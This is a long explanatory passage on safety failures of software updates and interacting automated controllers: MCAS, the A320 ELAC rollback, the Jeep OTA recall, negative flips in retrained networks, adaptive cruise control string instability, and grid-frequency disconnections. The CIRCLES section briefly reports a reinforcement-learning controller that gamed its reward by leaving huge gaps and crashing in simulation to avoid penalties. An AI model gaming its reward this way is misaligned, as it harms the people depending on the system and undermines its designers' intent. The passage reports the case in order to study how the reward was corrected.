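Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. A repair shop had miscalibrated one of the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors, and the flight-control software MCAS activated more than 20 times as the pilots tried to counteract it. The FAA ordered crews to follow a revised emergency procedure, which still depended on pilots reacting correctly. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after another false angle-of-attack reading, killing 157 people, and regulators grounded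 the 737 MAX.

According to the FAA (2020), MCAS kept activating because it reset whenever a pilot used and released the electric trim switch. If the reading was still high, it moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. Each movement was a fixed amount, regardless of the stabiliser's position. Two full activations without correction would move the stabiliser 5 degrees, which would have taken nine activations under the original limit.

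Boeing had already built a more cautious version of MCAS for the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker.

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX, 2016 redesign | 737 MAX, 2020 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors | At least two | One | Two, with protection against a false reading |
| Activations | One at a time, without repeats | Repeated | One per high-angle event |
| Authority | Limited | Up to 2.5 degrees each time | Stops while the pilot can still control the nose with the elevator |

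The 2020 correction also added a monitor that can detect and shut down false stabiliser commands from the flight control computers. The FAA spent more than 60,000 hours on its review. The main safeguards did not depend on anything Boeing learned from the crashes, because the tanker already had them.

Boeing says it told the FAA many times that MCAS had been changed to operate at low speeds, and that FAA staff observed this in flight tests. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA's test pilots knew about the change but key certification engineers did not, and that Boeing had submitted no certification documents on it (AIN, *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data*, 2020). Both accounts can be true, because an assessment can be out of date even if someone at the regulator knows about the change.

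Boeing also had a financial reason to make MCAS look minor. In 2013, employees agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing function, because emphasising that it was new might bring "greater certification and training impact". The inspector general's 2021 report, quoted in The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*, found that the FAA relied on manufacturers to identify significant changes. Boeing therefore had a large say in whether MCAS received a closer review, which Boeing would have had to pay for.

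### A safety upgrade on the A320

The Airbus A320 has two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which help control pitch and roll. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) presents ELAC software version L104 as a way to reduce the risk of losing control in flight. L104 keeps some automatic protections available after more kinds of equipment failure. It also limits how far pilots can raise the nose in a degraded control mode, which delays a stall.

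On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 was cruising from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, reproduced in *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA, says the event lasted four to five seconds and suggests that control was passing from one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) to the other. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement.

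Airbus (2025) concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data needed by the flight controls. A high-energy particle can strike a chip and change a stored 0 to a 1. If the software stores an elevator angle of 1 degree as the number 100, in hundredths of a degree, flipping the binary digit worth 1,024 changes the stored number to 1,124, or 11.24 degrees.

In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) explains that software provides part of a computer's protection against radiation, so an update can make the computer more vulnerable. On the A380's landing gear system, he and his colleagues stored three copies of every critical value so that the program could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from the others. EASA says the L104 update introduced the ELAC's susceptibility. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function without enough protection of this type and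 without a cross-check by another computer, but he calls this a guess. Airbus has not published its safety assessment of L104, which presumably assumed that the ELAC would still tolerate corrupted data with the new functions added.

On 28 November, Airbus told operators to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) estimates three hours of work per aircraft. EASA made the change mandatory the same day because, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could overstress the aircraft's structure. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* reports that the order affected around 6,000 aircraft, some of which needed replacement computers. Within days, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the change, by Airbus' count in FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

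Such a fast correction was possible because the old version was available, tested and known not to have this weakness. But returning to it also removed the protections that L104 had added. Operators could not safely return to just any earlier version. The U.S. Department of Transportation had published an order to upgrade the ELAC software after ice or other blockages affected several angle-of-attack sensors at once, so a much older version could bring back that hazard. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order and allowed later versions of the ELAC that do not have the fault.

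Operators also have to know which software version each aircraft carries. Airlines can load new software onto some ELACs without replacing the hardware, and Airbus warns that they then can't tell the version by looking at the unit. An airline with poor records could therefore miss an affected aircraft.

### An infotainment update that stopped Jeeps

On 10 October 2025, owners of some Jeep Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids installed an over-the-air update for Uconnect, the car's infotainment system. Some soon reported error messages and sudden losses of power while driving, according to Cars.com's *24,000-Plus Jeep Wrangler 4xe PHEVs Recalled for Software Update Issue*.

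In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), the manufacturer, FCA US, attributes the fault to incomplete communication between the hybrid control processor and the telematics module, which connects the car to outside networks. The update had changed the telematics module's software. The incomplete communication could make the processor reset, and if that happened on the road, the car could lose power without warning.

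FCA US does not say what its earlier safety assessment assumed about the telematics module. The release makes sense only if the company believed that a fault in the module could not interrupt propulsion. That could be a reasonable belief about a module that plays music and reports the car's position, but it depends on how the processor handles a missing or incomplete message. A more robust processor would have ignored the bad message and kept the car moving.

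On 14 October, NHTSA told FCA US that it had received more than 200 complaints. The company found 235 records of its own that might concern the fault, some of which may describe the same cars, but knew of no crashes or injuries. Two days later, it decided the cars had a safety defect, and recalled 24,238 of them. As an interim fix, it changed a policy on its servers to prevent the power loss. The final repair was still in development when the company mailed letters to owners on 20 November, according to the recall record *Loss of drive power from over-the-air software update*.

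### Checking a change before and after release

Change impact analysis means working out everything a modification could affect before deciding what to reassess. DO-178C for aircraft and ISO 26262 for cars both require it. Engineers list the functions, inputs, outputs, timing and memory that will change. They trace each item to the components that use it, then find every hazard and assumption in the safety assessment that involves those components.

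For MCAS, the analysis would start with the increase in the movement limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Engineers would reassess how severe an uncommanded nose-down movement is at the new limit, including when it repeats. If a single movement could now endanger the aircraft, they could no longer let one sensor trigger it. They would also have to test the assumed reaction time with ordinary airline pilots facing several alarms at once.

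The method finds only the connections engineers know about. In the Jeep, the important connection ran from a module with no obvious role in driving to one the car needed in order to move. The analysis can also go wrong at the start, if someone classifies a change as minor and so nobody does the detailed work.

Regression testing means running the old tests on the new version to find what no longer works. It catches many ordinary mistakes, but it can check only behaviour that someone has written a test for. The usual tests of L104 could all have passed, because the software may well calculate the right answer when its memory is intact. To find the weakness, testers would have to corrupt the memory deliberately. One megabyte of memory has about 8.4 million bits, so flipping each one once, at one test per second, would take 97 days. Even that would not cover every moment at which a flip could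 occur. Testers therefore concentrate on critical values, so the impact analysis must identify those values correctly.

A staged release sends the update to a small part of the fleet first. Owners of the 24,238 affected Jeeps made more than 200 complaints in four days, a rate of about 0.8%. If FCA US had started with 1% of those cars, or 242, it could have expected about two complaints, with about an 86% chance of at least one. One or two complaints might not have stood out, but if the cars had automatically reported every processor reset, the company could have stopped the release with 99% of owners unaffected.

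Staging is much less effective at catching rare faults. Suppose a fault like the one in L104 causes an upset once in 10 million flight hours. Sixty aircraft each flying 250 hours a month would accumulate 45,000 hours in three months, with less than a 0.5% chance of an upset. The full fleet of 6,000 would have one about every seven months.

Airlines sometimes refuse to install software updates. Ostrower (2026), in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions*, reports that US carriers had avoided the newest flight management software for years because of its glitches, and preferred a version from nearly a decade ago. One bug in the newer version affects vertical navigation during missed approaches. WestJet encountered it in November 2024, and in October 2026 the FAA decided that it was not a safety risk, because pilots keep full control and the cockpit indications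 are clear. Keeping an old version with known faults can be sensible, but the 737 MAX 7 and MAX 10 depend on the newest versions, so their operators will not have that choice.

### UN Regulation 156

UN Regulation 156 turns some of these practices into legal requirements for vehicles. It has applied to new vehicle types in the European Union since July 2022 and to all new vehicles there since July 2024. The US does not use the UN's approval system, so the regulation did not apply to the American Jeeps.

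A carmaker needs a certificate for its software update management system and has to renew the certificate every three years. The system must record which software each vehicle has, identify which vehicles an update is for, and confirm that it is compatible with them. It must also identify how the updated system depends on other systems, and assess whether the update could affect safety or anything the authorities approved. If the update changes an approved characteristic, such as braking or emissions, the carmaker has to go back to the approval authority. A software identification number lets inspectors check that a car still matches its approval.

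For over-the-air updates, the maker must tell the owner what the update does and make sure the car has enough power to complete it. The car must prevent installation while driving if that could be unsafe. If installation fails or stops halfway, the car must restore the previous version or enter a safe state.

The requirement to examine links between systems applies directly to a fault like the Jeep's. The rollback requirement would help less, because it covers failed installations, and an update can install correctly and then cut the power on a motorway. The regulation also lets the manufacturer and the approval authority judge how much testing is enough, so a certificate is evidence that a company has a process for finding dangerous interactions, but not that the process will find a particular one.

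### Why retraining is different

When a programmer changes one line of hand-written code, an engineer can trace where its result is used. Retraining a neural network usually changes all of its weights, so any output might change, and impact analysis can't usefully narrow down the effects within the network. Engineers can still trace where the network's outputs are used, but they have to run tests to find out which outputs have changed.

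Suppose a network predicts whether a sector of airspace will receive too much traffic. Its developers retrain it on recent data and compare the old and new versions on the same 10,000 past cases. Accuracy rises from 95% to 96%, but the new version errs on 3% of the cases that the old version got right.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,215 | 285 | 9,500 |
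| Old version wrong | 385 | 115 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The new version corrected 385 errors and introduced 285, a net gain of 100 cases that raised average accuracy by one percentage point. Accuracy would have risen by the same amount if the new version had corrected 100 errors and introduced none. In this example, 71% of the remaining errors are new, which the two accuracy figures don't show.

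The new errors may also all occur in the same conditions. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 cases involve thunderstorms, and the old version was right in 285 of them. If the new errors are those 285 cases, and the new version is still wrong in the other 15, accuracy in thunderstorms falls from 95% to zero. Traffic managers who had learned to rely on the forecasts in bad weather would now be using forecasts that are always wrong in thunderstorms.

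An error that first appears after an update can do more damage than an old error of the same size, because people and other software have adapted to the old one. For example, an air traffic manager may know that a forecasting tool underestimates Friday evening traffic and add a few aircraft to its forecast. If retraining removes that error, the manager will overestimate traffic until someone explains the change.

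### Measuring and reducing reversals

Researchers call a case that goes from right to wrong a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of cases tested. In the example, it is 285 in 10,000, or 2.85%. If the new version's errors were independent of the old version's, the expected rate would be 95% × 4% = 3.8%.

Counting flips requires knowing the right answers, which may not arrive until later or at all. Developers can instead run both versions on live data, with only the old one in control, and look at where they disagree. For a yes-or-no forecast, every disagreement is either a correction or a new error. The example would produce 670 disagreements, few enough for experts to review.

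*Launch and Iterate* (2016), by Mahdi Milani Fard and colleagues at Google, examined the needless changes in predictions that occur when engineers repeatedly retrain a model. They found that training the new classifier to stay close to the previous one could make its predictions more stable without harming accuracy. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, showed that an update can improve the AI's accuracy but make the person and the AI perform worse together, because the person has learned when to trust the old version. They proposed penalising errors that the old version did not make, with a setting that controls the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility with the old version during training.

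Sijie Yan and colleagues developed a related method for image recognition, focal distillation, in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021). Training normally minimises a penalty for wrong answers. They add a second penalty for differences between the new network's outputs and the old one's, and give each training example a weight:

weight = α + β if the old network was right, or α if it was wrong

With α = 1 and β = 5, a departure from the old network counts six times as much on an example the old network got right as on one it got wrong. Training therefore allows the new network to correct old mistakes while strongly favoring the answers that were already right. This reduced negative flips. Averaging the outputs of several networks also reduced them, probably because random choices in training cause part of the difference between two versions, and averaging cancels some of that. Running several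 networks takes more computing power, which matters in an engine control unit or an aircraft.

*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Yuqing Xie and colleagues, 2021) found the same problem across a range of language tasks, and both imitating the old model and averaging helped there too. None of these experiments involved a control loop, in which one wrong output changes the next input. The methods also reduce reversals only on average and don't guarantee that a particular case won't reverse. For an infrastructure controller, I would want a separate limit on reversals for each important condition and a list of cases that must never reverse. Checking the limits takes a lot of data. By the 3/n rule, showing that fewer than one in 1,000 correct thunderstorm forecasts reverse takes 3,000 such forecasts with no reversals.

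### Frozen models, bounded retraining and learning in use

A frozen model avoids reversals because it never changes, but distribution shift can still raise its error rate. If the developer then retrains the model, the result has to be assessed as a new version.

As a compromise, the regulator can approve retraining within set bounds. It agrees in advance what may change and how the developer will test it, and the developer can then release new versions without a fresh application each time. The US Food and Drug Administration already allows this for medical devices under a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the intended modifications, the methods for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks.

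A plan for the traffic forecaster might allow retraining every three months on new data, with the same inputs, outputs and network design. Each new version would need at least 95% accuracy in every type of weather, a negative flip rate below 1%, and no reversals on 500 critical cases. The new version would run alongside the old one for a month before replacing it, and the old one would stay available. The retrained network in the example would fail because its negative flip rate is 2.85%, despite its higher average accuracy. As with the runway detector, the developers would need fresh test cases for each round.

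The bounds can miss failures that the regulator did not foresee. For example, if nobody listed thunderstorms as a separate condition, a version that fails in them could still meet an overall limit. A plan also covers only the component, so somebody has to check whether a different pattern of errors could disrupt the systems that use its output.

When a controller learns in use, there is no pause between changing it and relying on it. A controller that updates its weights once a minute has 525,600 versions a year, and no team can run a full set of regression tests on each. Developers could hold back each update until it passes an automatic test, but that is bounded retraining on a faster cycle. Otherwise they have to limit how far the weights can move or rely on an independent monitor, which will not detect a reversal that stays within the monitor's limits.

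Correcting a fault across a fleet would also be harder if each aircraft's software learned separately. EASA named L104 as the affected ELAC version and L103+ as its replacement, so mechanics could check each aircraft against those labels. If 6,000 aircraft had each learned separately, they would have 6,000 versions, and investigators would have to examine each one to find out which had the fault. Operators could restore the last version the manufacturer had tested, if they had kept a copy, but every aircraft would lose what it had learned since.

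## Cars whose automatic speed controls follow one another

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a car at a speed the driver has chosen and slows it when a slower vehicle is ahead. ACC can cause trouble even when every car works as its maker intended, whereas the Jeeps lost power because of a faulty update. Even if each car in a line follows the one ahead safely, a slight slowdown at the front can grow into hard braking at the back.

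Carmakers don't publish how their systems work, but adaptive cruise control has traditionally used hand-written formulas. A learned controller that reacted in the same way would cause the same problem. A large experiment on a Tennessee motorway instead used learned controllers to smooth traffic.

### How a small dip grows

The driver chooses a top speed and one of several gaps to the car ahead, measured in seconds. At 100 km/h, a gap of 1.5 seconds is about 42 metres. A radar or camera measures the distance to the car ahead and how quickly that distance is changing. The controller works out how much to speed up or slow down, adjusts the engine's torque, and applies the brakes if necessary. The cycle then repeats.

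Suppose the car ahead slows from 100 to 95 km/h for a few seconds. The follower takes about a second to respond, and by then the gap is too short. Matching the other car's 95 km/h would only stop the gap from shrinking further, so the follower slows to 94.5 km/h to open it up again. Its dip is 5.5 km/h, 10% larger than the one it reacted to. The next car reacts to a dip of 5.5 km/h and slows by 6.05. If this continues, the tenth follower slows by

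5 × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 13 km/h

and the 32nd has to stop. The first few drivers would notice nothing unusual.

A line of cars is string stable if a speed disturbance at any frequency does not grow from one car to the next. Frequency here means how quickly the speed swings up and down, and engineers can treat any dip as a mixture of slow and fast swings. The transfer function, Γ, describes how a follower responds to each frequency. Its magnitude is the size of the follower's swing divided by the size of the swing ahead, so the condition is:

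|Γ(jω)| ≤ 1 for every frequency ω

In the example, the magnitude is 1.1 and the line is unstable.

What determines Γ is easiest to see in a simple model that Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2020) used in *Are Commercially Implemented Adaptive Cruise Control Systems String Stable?*:

acceleration = k₁ × (gap − η − T × own speed) + k₂ × (speed of car ahead − own speed)

T is the chosen time gap and η is the distance the car would keep at a standstill. The constants k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car reacts to a wrong gap and to a difference in speed. The full model also has a sensor delay. Without the delay, the transfer function is

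Γ(s) = (k₂s + k₁) / (s² + (k₁T + k₂)s + k₁)

and the condition for string stability simplifies to

k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

Longer gaps and stronger reactions both help keep the line stable. In one of the paper's examples, k₁ = k₂ = 0.2 and the gap is 1.5 seconds, so the left side is 1.05 and each car enlarges a swing that repeats every 21 seconds by about 12%. The gap would have to be at least 2.3 seconds to make the line stable, and a sensor delay makes the requirement stricter.

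### Tests of production cars

Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 models from two makers over more than 1,200 miles. In most tests, one car followed a lead car that changed speed on a fixed schedule. They then chose the constants that best reproduced each car's behaviour. All seven models were string unstable at both their shortest and longest gaps. The fitted values of k₁ were at most 0.064, those of k₂ at most 0.293, and the time gaps at most 2.2 seconds. Even a car that combined all three maximums would reach only 1.6 in the simplified condition, below the required 2.

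The researchers tested this with a line of real cars. Seven identical cars, set to their shortest following gap, drove behind a computer-controlled lead car that slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each braked harder than the one ahead. The last car fell below 25 mph, the minimum speed for its ACC, which switched off and returned control to the driver. The initial 6 mph drop in speed had grown to 25 mph, an increase of about 23% per car. The handover is itself a safety concern because the driver had to take over during the hardest braking, after a period with little to do.

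In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019), Gunter, Janssen and colleagues had earlier reported a milder result for a 2015 electric car. The car's ACC was also string unstable, but in simulations it still damped some disturbances in lines of moderate length. The two results are compatible because a system is string unstable if it amplifies swings at any frequency, even if it damps many of the dips that occur in ordinary traffic.

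*Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control* (Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues, 2021) describes tests of a more varied line of cars by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In October 2019, ten cars from seven brands followed a lead car around two Hungarian test tracks at 30 to 60 km/h. The first track was a nearly flat circle, where the lead car braked on purpose. The second had bends and slopes, and the lead car tried to hold a constant speed there.

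| Gap setting | Dip from first to last ACC car, flat circle | Traffic flow lost in one 20 km/h slowdown, flat circle | Bends and slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | More than doubled | 407 cars per hour | Grew most |
| Medium | Roughly unchanged | 106 cars per hour | Not tested |
| Long | Almost halved | 4 cars per hour | Grew, but less |

The lost flow is the difference between the traffic the line carried while slowing down and while speeding up again.

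On the second track, the road alone could start a wave. In one run at the short gap, the first car slowed to 26 km/h where a downhill stretch turned uphill, and the last slowed to almost 10 km/h. No cars crashed, but several times a driver or the automatic emergency brakes had to intervene. A Toyota seemed to damp disturbances in every test. Ciuffo and colleagues caution that this could reflect its place in the line, because they did not test every order of cars.

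Other tests support the main point. Ciuffo and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which seven cars drove almost 500 km on public roads, and the line became unstable when all of them used ACC. AA4CC, a research group at the Czech Technical University, found the same instability when it tested volunteers' own cars on an airport taxiway. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025), a review of such tests, also links short gaps to instability and longer ones to stability.

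This does not prove that ACC makes traffic worse, because human drivers also amplify disturbances. Gunter and colleagues did not compare the cars with human drivers, and they acknowledge that ACC might do better.

### The CIRCLES experiment

A single car can amplify a stop-and-go wave, but it can also shrink one by driving differently. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes an experiment with 21 cars on a circular track, where a wave formed within about a minute and a half without any obstacle. One car then began to control its speed differently, and the wave faded. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) notes that the wave returned when that car went back to normal human driving.

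The CIRCLES project, run by several universities with carmakers' help, tried this on a real motorway. In November 2022 it put 100 cars into the morning traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain the design in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*. A central server collected traffic data and recommended a speed for each stretch of road. In 97 of the cars, a neural network used that recommendation to choose the top speed and the gap (about 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds) for the car's own ACC. A small computer then entered these settings by imitating presses of the steering-wheel buttons.

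The network never controlled the engine or brakes directly, and the factory adaptive cruise control still kept the distance to the car ahead. Hand-written limits kept the requested speed between 20 and 73 mph, and no more than 15 mph below or 5 mph above the car's recent average speed.

Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) describe how they trained the controller in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*. In simulation, a lead car replayed a drive recorded on the same motorway. The learning car followed it, with 24 simulated human drivers behind. The researchers first rewarded the learning car for saving its own fuel and accelerating gently. It learned to leave very large gaps, and to crash because this avoided further penalties. In later versions, they rewarded it for saving fuel across all 25 cars and reduced the reward when it followed too closely or too far back. With these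 changes, the simulated crashes stopped.

In one simulation of congested traffic, putting the learned controller in 4% of cars improved average fuel economy by 9.1%. But a control network that worked well in slow traffic cut average speed by more than a quarter when the road was clear, so the team used a second network above 60 mph.

On Monday of the test week, more than 80 cars used ordinary ACC while the team tested the learned controller on five others. Those tests exposed several faults. The server sent only default values, and the requested speed jumped to 59 mph when a car was at a standstill. Bad weather cancelled the main test on Tuesday. More than 80 cars used the learned controller on Wednesday and Thursday, but the server was offline for about ten minutes on the first day and slow or unresponsive on the second. Engineers then fixed the server, and the full fleet ran on Friday.

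The 59 mph fault shows why it helped to leave the factory ACC controlling the gap. A request for 59 mph does not make the ACC drive into a car stopped just ahead. The same request could have made the car accelerate if no other car was in range, so the limits on the requested speed were also necessary.

The motorway's 276 cameras, spread along 4.2 miles, recorded about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning. Jang and colleagues found that vehicles close behind a controlled car varied less in speed and, by their estimate, used less fuel than vehicles further back. In slower traffic on Friday, the spread of speeds and accelerations was 10.23 for vehicles up to 300 metres behind a controlled car, 29% lower than the 14.40 for those 300 to 600 metres behind.

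This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because nobody knows what the traffic would have done without the controlled cars. Comparing days does not settle this, since traffic varies from day to day and the only morning without controlled cars had bad weather. Comparing vehicles near the controlled cars with those farther away is also unreliable. The nearer vehicles drove more slowly on average, which could account for some of the fuel saving, and they may have been in different lanes or on different stretches of road. The 9.1% saving comes from simulation, not from measurements on the motorway. The experiment was not designed to show whether the controlled cars reduced crashes.

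Smoothing traffic may not require machine learning. During the same week, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) ran a single car with a hand-written controller. They report in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* that it reduced speed oscillations in dense traffic. A later paper on the same idea, *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026), grew out of numerous field experiments in autumn 2025.

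### Short gaps, comfort and communication

The simplest remedy for unstable ACC is a longer gap, but this reduces the number of cars a road can carry. Suppose each car takes up 7 metres, including the space it would leave at a standstill. At 100 km/h, each lane can carry about 2,500 cars an hour with a gap of 1.2 seconds, but only about 1,400 with the 2.3 seconds needed in the earlier example. Long gaps also encourage other drivers to cut in, which creates new disturbances.

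Part of the advantage of short gaps disappears once traffic is disturbed. In the Hungarian test, the short-gap line carried about as many cars as human drivers at a steady speed, but after the 20 km/h slowdown it recovered with roughly the same flow as the medium-gap line. On the hilly track, setting just one or two cars in the middle to a long gap noticeably reduced the loss.

Makers could keep the short gap and make the car react more strongly, but the ride would be less comfortable. With k₁ at 0.2 and a gap of 1.2 seconds, k₂ would have to rise from 0.2 to about 0.71. The follower would then brake about three and a half times as hard in response to the car ahead being 5 km/h slower. It would also react more strongly to small measurement errors. If the reaction is too strong for the sensor delay, the car's own speed can start to surge, like that of the badly tuned idling engine.

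Communication between cars eases this conflict by reducing the delay. A car that receives a radio message when the driver ahead brakes can respond before the gap changes. It can also respond to cars further ahead that its radar cannot see. Ciuffo and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment with four cars in which production ACC was string unstable and a version with communication was not.

*Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning* (2025) describes a line of four experimental vehicles in which each responds to the two ahead of it, where there are two. This makes the stability condition stricter, because the response to each of the two may be at most half the size of the original swing if the combined response is not to exceed it. The design met this condition in calculations and simulation before the researchers tried it on the vehicles. In everyday traffic, many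 cars have no compatible radio, and messages can fail to arrive. A car that relies on messages to keep a short gap must detect their loss quickly and drop back without starting a new wave.

### Why approving one car at a time misses the problem

An inspector who tests the first follower in the 10% example will see it slow by 5.5 km/h instead of 5, keep a safe distance and return smoothly to its old speed. It passes any reasonable test of safety and comfort. A hazard analysis under ISO 26262 might not reveal the problem, because no component has failed. The danger appears only when many such cars follow one another, and no single maker is responsible for the whole line.

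Ciuffo and colleagues wrote in 2021 that regulators treated adaptive cruise control (ACC) as a comfort feature under the driver's supervision, with no legal requirements for putting it on the market. They recommended that regulators require both ACC and more advanced automated driving systems not to disrupt traffic.

An inspector could check such a requirement with only two cars by measuring how much the follower enlarges a dip in speed. But small errors in that estimate compound with each additional car. The model that Gunter and colleagues fitted to their two-car tests implied that a dip would grow by about 18% per car, but in the real line it grew by about 23%. After seven cars, the model predicted a lowest speed of about 31 mph, while the real car fell below 25 mph. Regulators would therefore need a safety margin and occasional tests with longer lines of different car models.

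A learned controller would need more tests. The transfer function is accurate only if a dip twice as large produces a response twice as large, which is roughly true of simple formulas but need not be true of a neural network. A network could damp a dip of 5 km/h and amplify one of 20 km/h, so inspectors would have to vary the size of the dip as well as its frequency. Five sizes, ten frequencies, six speeds and three gap settings make 900 tests, or 30 hours of driving at two minutes each. That is manageable for one version of the software, but the maker would have to repeat the tests after every retraining.

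## Thousands of identical controllers reacting at once

Thousands of machines can create a disturbance if they all measure the same signal and respond at the same moment. Each response may be harmless, or may even protect the machine that makes it, but the total can be dangerous. The machines don't have to pass the disturbance to one another, as happens in a line of cars, where it grows with each car. It can also occur when every unit is working correctly, whereas the backup in the UK flight-plan system failed because it had the same fault as the main unit.

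Solar installations in Germany and data centres in Virginia reacted according to fixed settings, without machine learning. Waymo's driverless taxis rely heavily on learned components, but when many of them stopped in San Francisco in December 2025, the immediate cause was a company rule about when a car should ask a person for help.

### The 50.2 Hz problem

Alternating current in continental Europe completes 50 cycles a second. This frequency rises when generators produce more power than customers use, and falls when they produce less. Every solar installation has an inverter, which converts the panels' direct current into alternating current and measures the grid's frequency.

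FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), from a German technical body for electricity networks, explains that generators on the local grid previously had to disconnect when the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. This is sensible for a single rooftop, because a high frequency means the grid has too much power. But according to the study, about 315,000 solar installations above 10 kW, with a combined capacity of about 9 GW, needed new settings.

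If the controllers switched off independently, the effect on the grid would be very small. Suppose each is off 1% of the time. On average 3,150 would be off, and the number would rarely differ from that by more than 170, or about 5 MW. If they share a threshold, the grid can lose 9,000 MW at once.

The reserve for the whole connected European grid can make up for a loss of up to 3 GW, according to *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from Germany's economics ministry (BMWi). If a surplus of 1 GW has pushed the frequency to 50.2 Hz on a sunny day, losing 9 GW of solar power turns the surplus into a shortage of 8 GW. The reserve can cover only 3 GW of that, which leaves 5 GW missing, and the ministry could not rule out a blackout.

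The problem extended beyond Germany. ENTSO-E's *Assessment of the System security with respect to disconnection rules* (2012), from the association of European grid operators, estimated that small generators with unsuitable settings had a capacity of about 35 GW across continental Europe by the end of 2010. It also explains that the danger could stay hidden because the settings make no difference until the frequency is 0.2 Hz away from its target, so years of normal operation provide no evidence about them. Testing inverters one at a time would not reveal the danger either, since an inverter that disconnects at exactly 50.2 Hz passes.

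### Spreading the thresholds

In 2012 the German government ordered owners and grid operators to change the settings. Inverters now had to reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose, if they were capable of it. If they cut it by 4% for every 0.1 Hz above 50.2 Hz, for example, 9 GW of solar power would fall by only 0.36 GW at 50.3 Hz.

Some older inverters could only switch off completely, so the government's ordinance gave them different thresholds, from 50.25 to 51 Hz in steps of 0.05. If all 9 GW were spread evenly over those 16 values, each step would remove about 0.56 GW, less than a fifth of the reserve. Each group that disconnects also reduces the surplus, so the frequency may stop rising before it reaches the next threshold, even though the inverters don't communicate.

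If every inverter reconnected at the same frequency, the sudden power could push the frequency back up and make them all disconnect again. FNN's options therefore included making inverters wait 30 or 60 seconds before reconnecting. Inverters with different thresholds would also reconnect at different frequencies.

FNN estimated that the solar retrofit would take about three years and cost €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €560 per installation. Technicians had to visit most sites because few of the smaller systems allowed remote changes. According to *System Stability Regulation*, a page for Germany's grid operators, a published list matched each type of inverter to a permitted solution. pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations* (2014) reports that the upgrade of some 90,000 medium-sized systems was delayed because it involved network operators, owners, installers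 and manufacturers.

Engineers then found a similar problem at low frequency. BMWi reports that wind farms, biomass plants and other small generators with a combined capacity of 27 GW would disconnect if the frequency fell to 49.5 Hz. This is worse than the original problem, because a low frequency means the grid is already short of power. In December 2014 the government extended the retrofit to about 21,000 of these facilities.

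The gradual reduction seems to work. Clean Energy Wire reports that it has been compulsory for solar inverters across Europe since 2018 and has already helped steady the frequency on some occasions.

### Data centres that left the grid together

In Virginia, the problem on 10 July 2024 was a sudden loss of demand. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's main power grids, reconstructs the event in its *Incident Review*.

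At about 7 pm, a device that protects a 230 kV line against lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Automatic equipment disconnected the line within a fraction of a second, then reconnected it in case the fault had cleared. The fault was permanent, so repeated attempts from both ends of the line produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each one cut the local voltage to 25–40% of normal.

Data centres have batteries that take over during such dips and last long enough to start a backup generator. Many were also set to count the dips and, typically after three in one minute, switch to backup power until somebody reconnected them by hand. This is a reasonable precaution for one data centre, because repeated dips may signal that a longer power cut is coming.

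The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand dropped off with it. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, most of which did not return for hours. Yet the six dips together lasted only 0.34 seconds, far less time than the batteries must supply power while a generator starts.

With less demand, the frequency rose from the American standard of 60 Hz to 60.047 Hz, and the voltage reached 7% above normal. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* puts the number of data centres at 60, but its headline is more alarming than NERC's findings. NERC concluded that neither the frequency nor the voltage rose enough to threaten reliability, though operators had to act to bring the voltage down. NERC was more concerned about what would happen as data centres grew.

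NERC attributes most of the loss to how the line's reconnection sequence interacted with the data centres' counting rule, though both worked as intended. If more than a minute had separated each pair of reconnection attempts from the next, no minute would have contained three dips, but the line would have stayed out of service longer whenever the first attempt failed.

### A larger loss in 2026, and the rules that followed

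Northern Virginia lost a similar amount of demand in February 2025. PJM, which runs the grid there and in much of the eastern US, puts the loss at about 1,500 MW. Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* reports that NERC's chief engineer put it at 1,800 MW.

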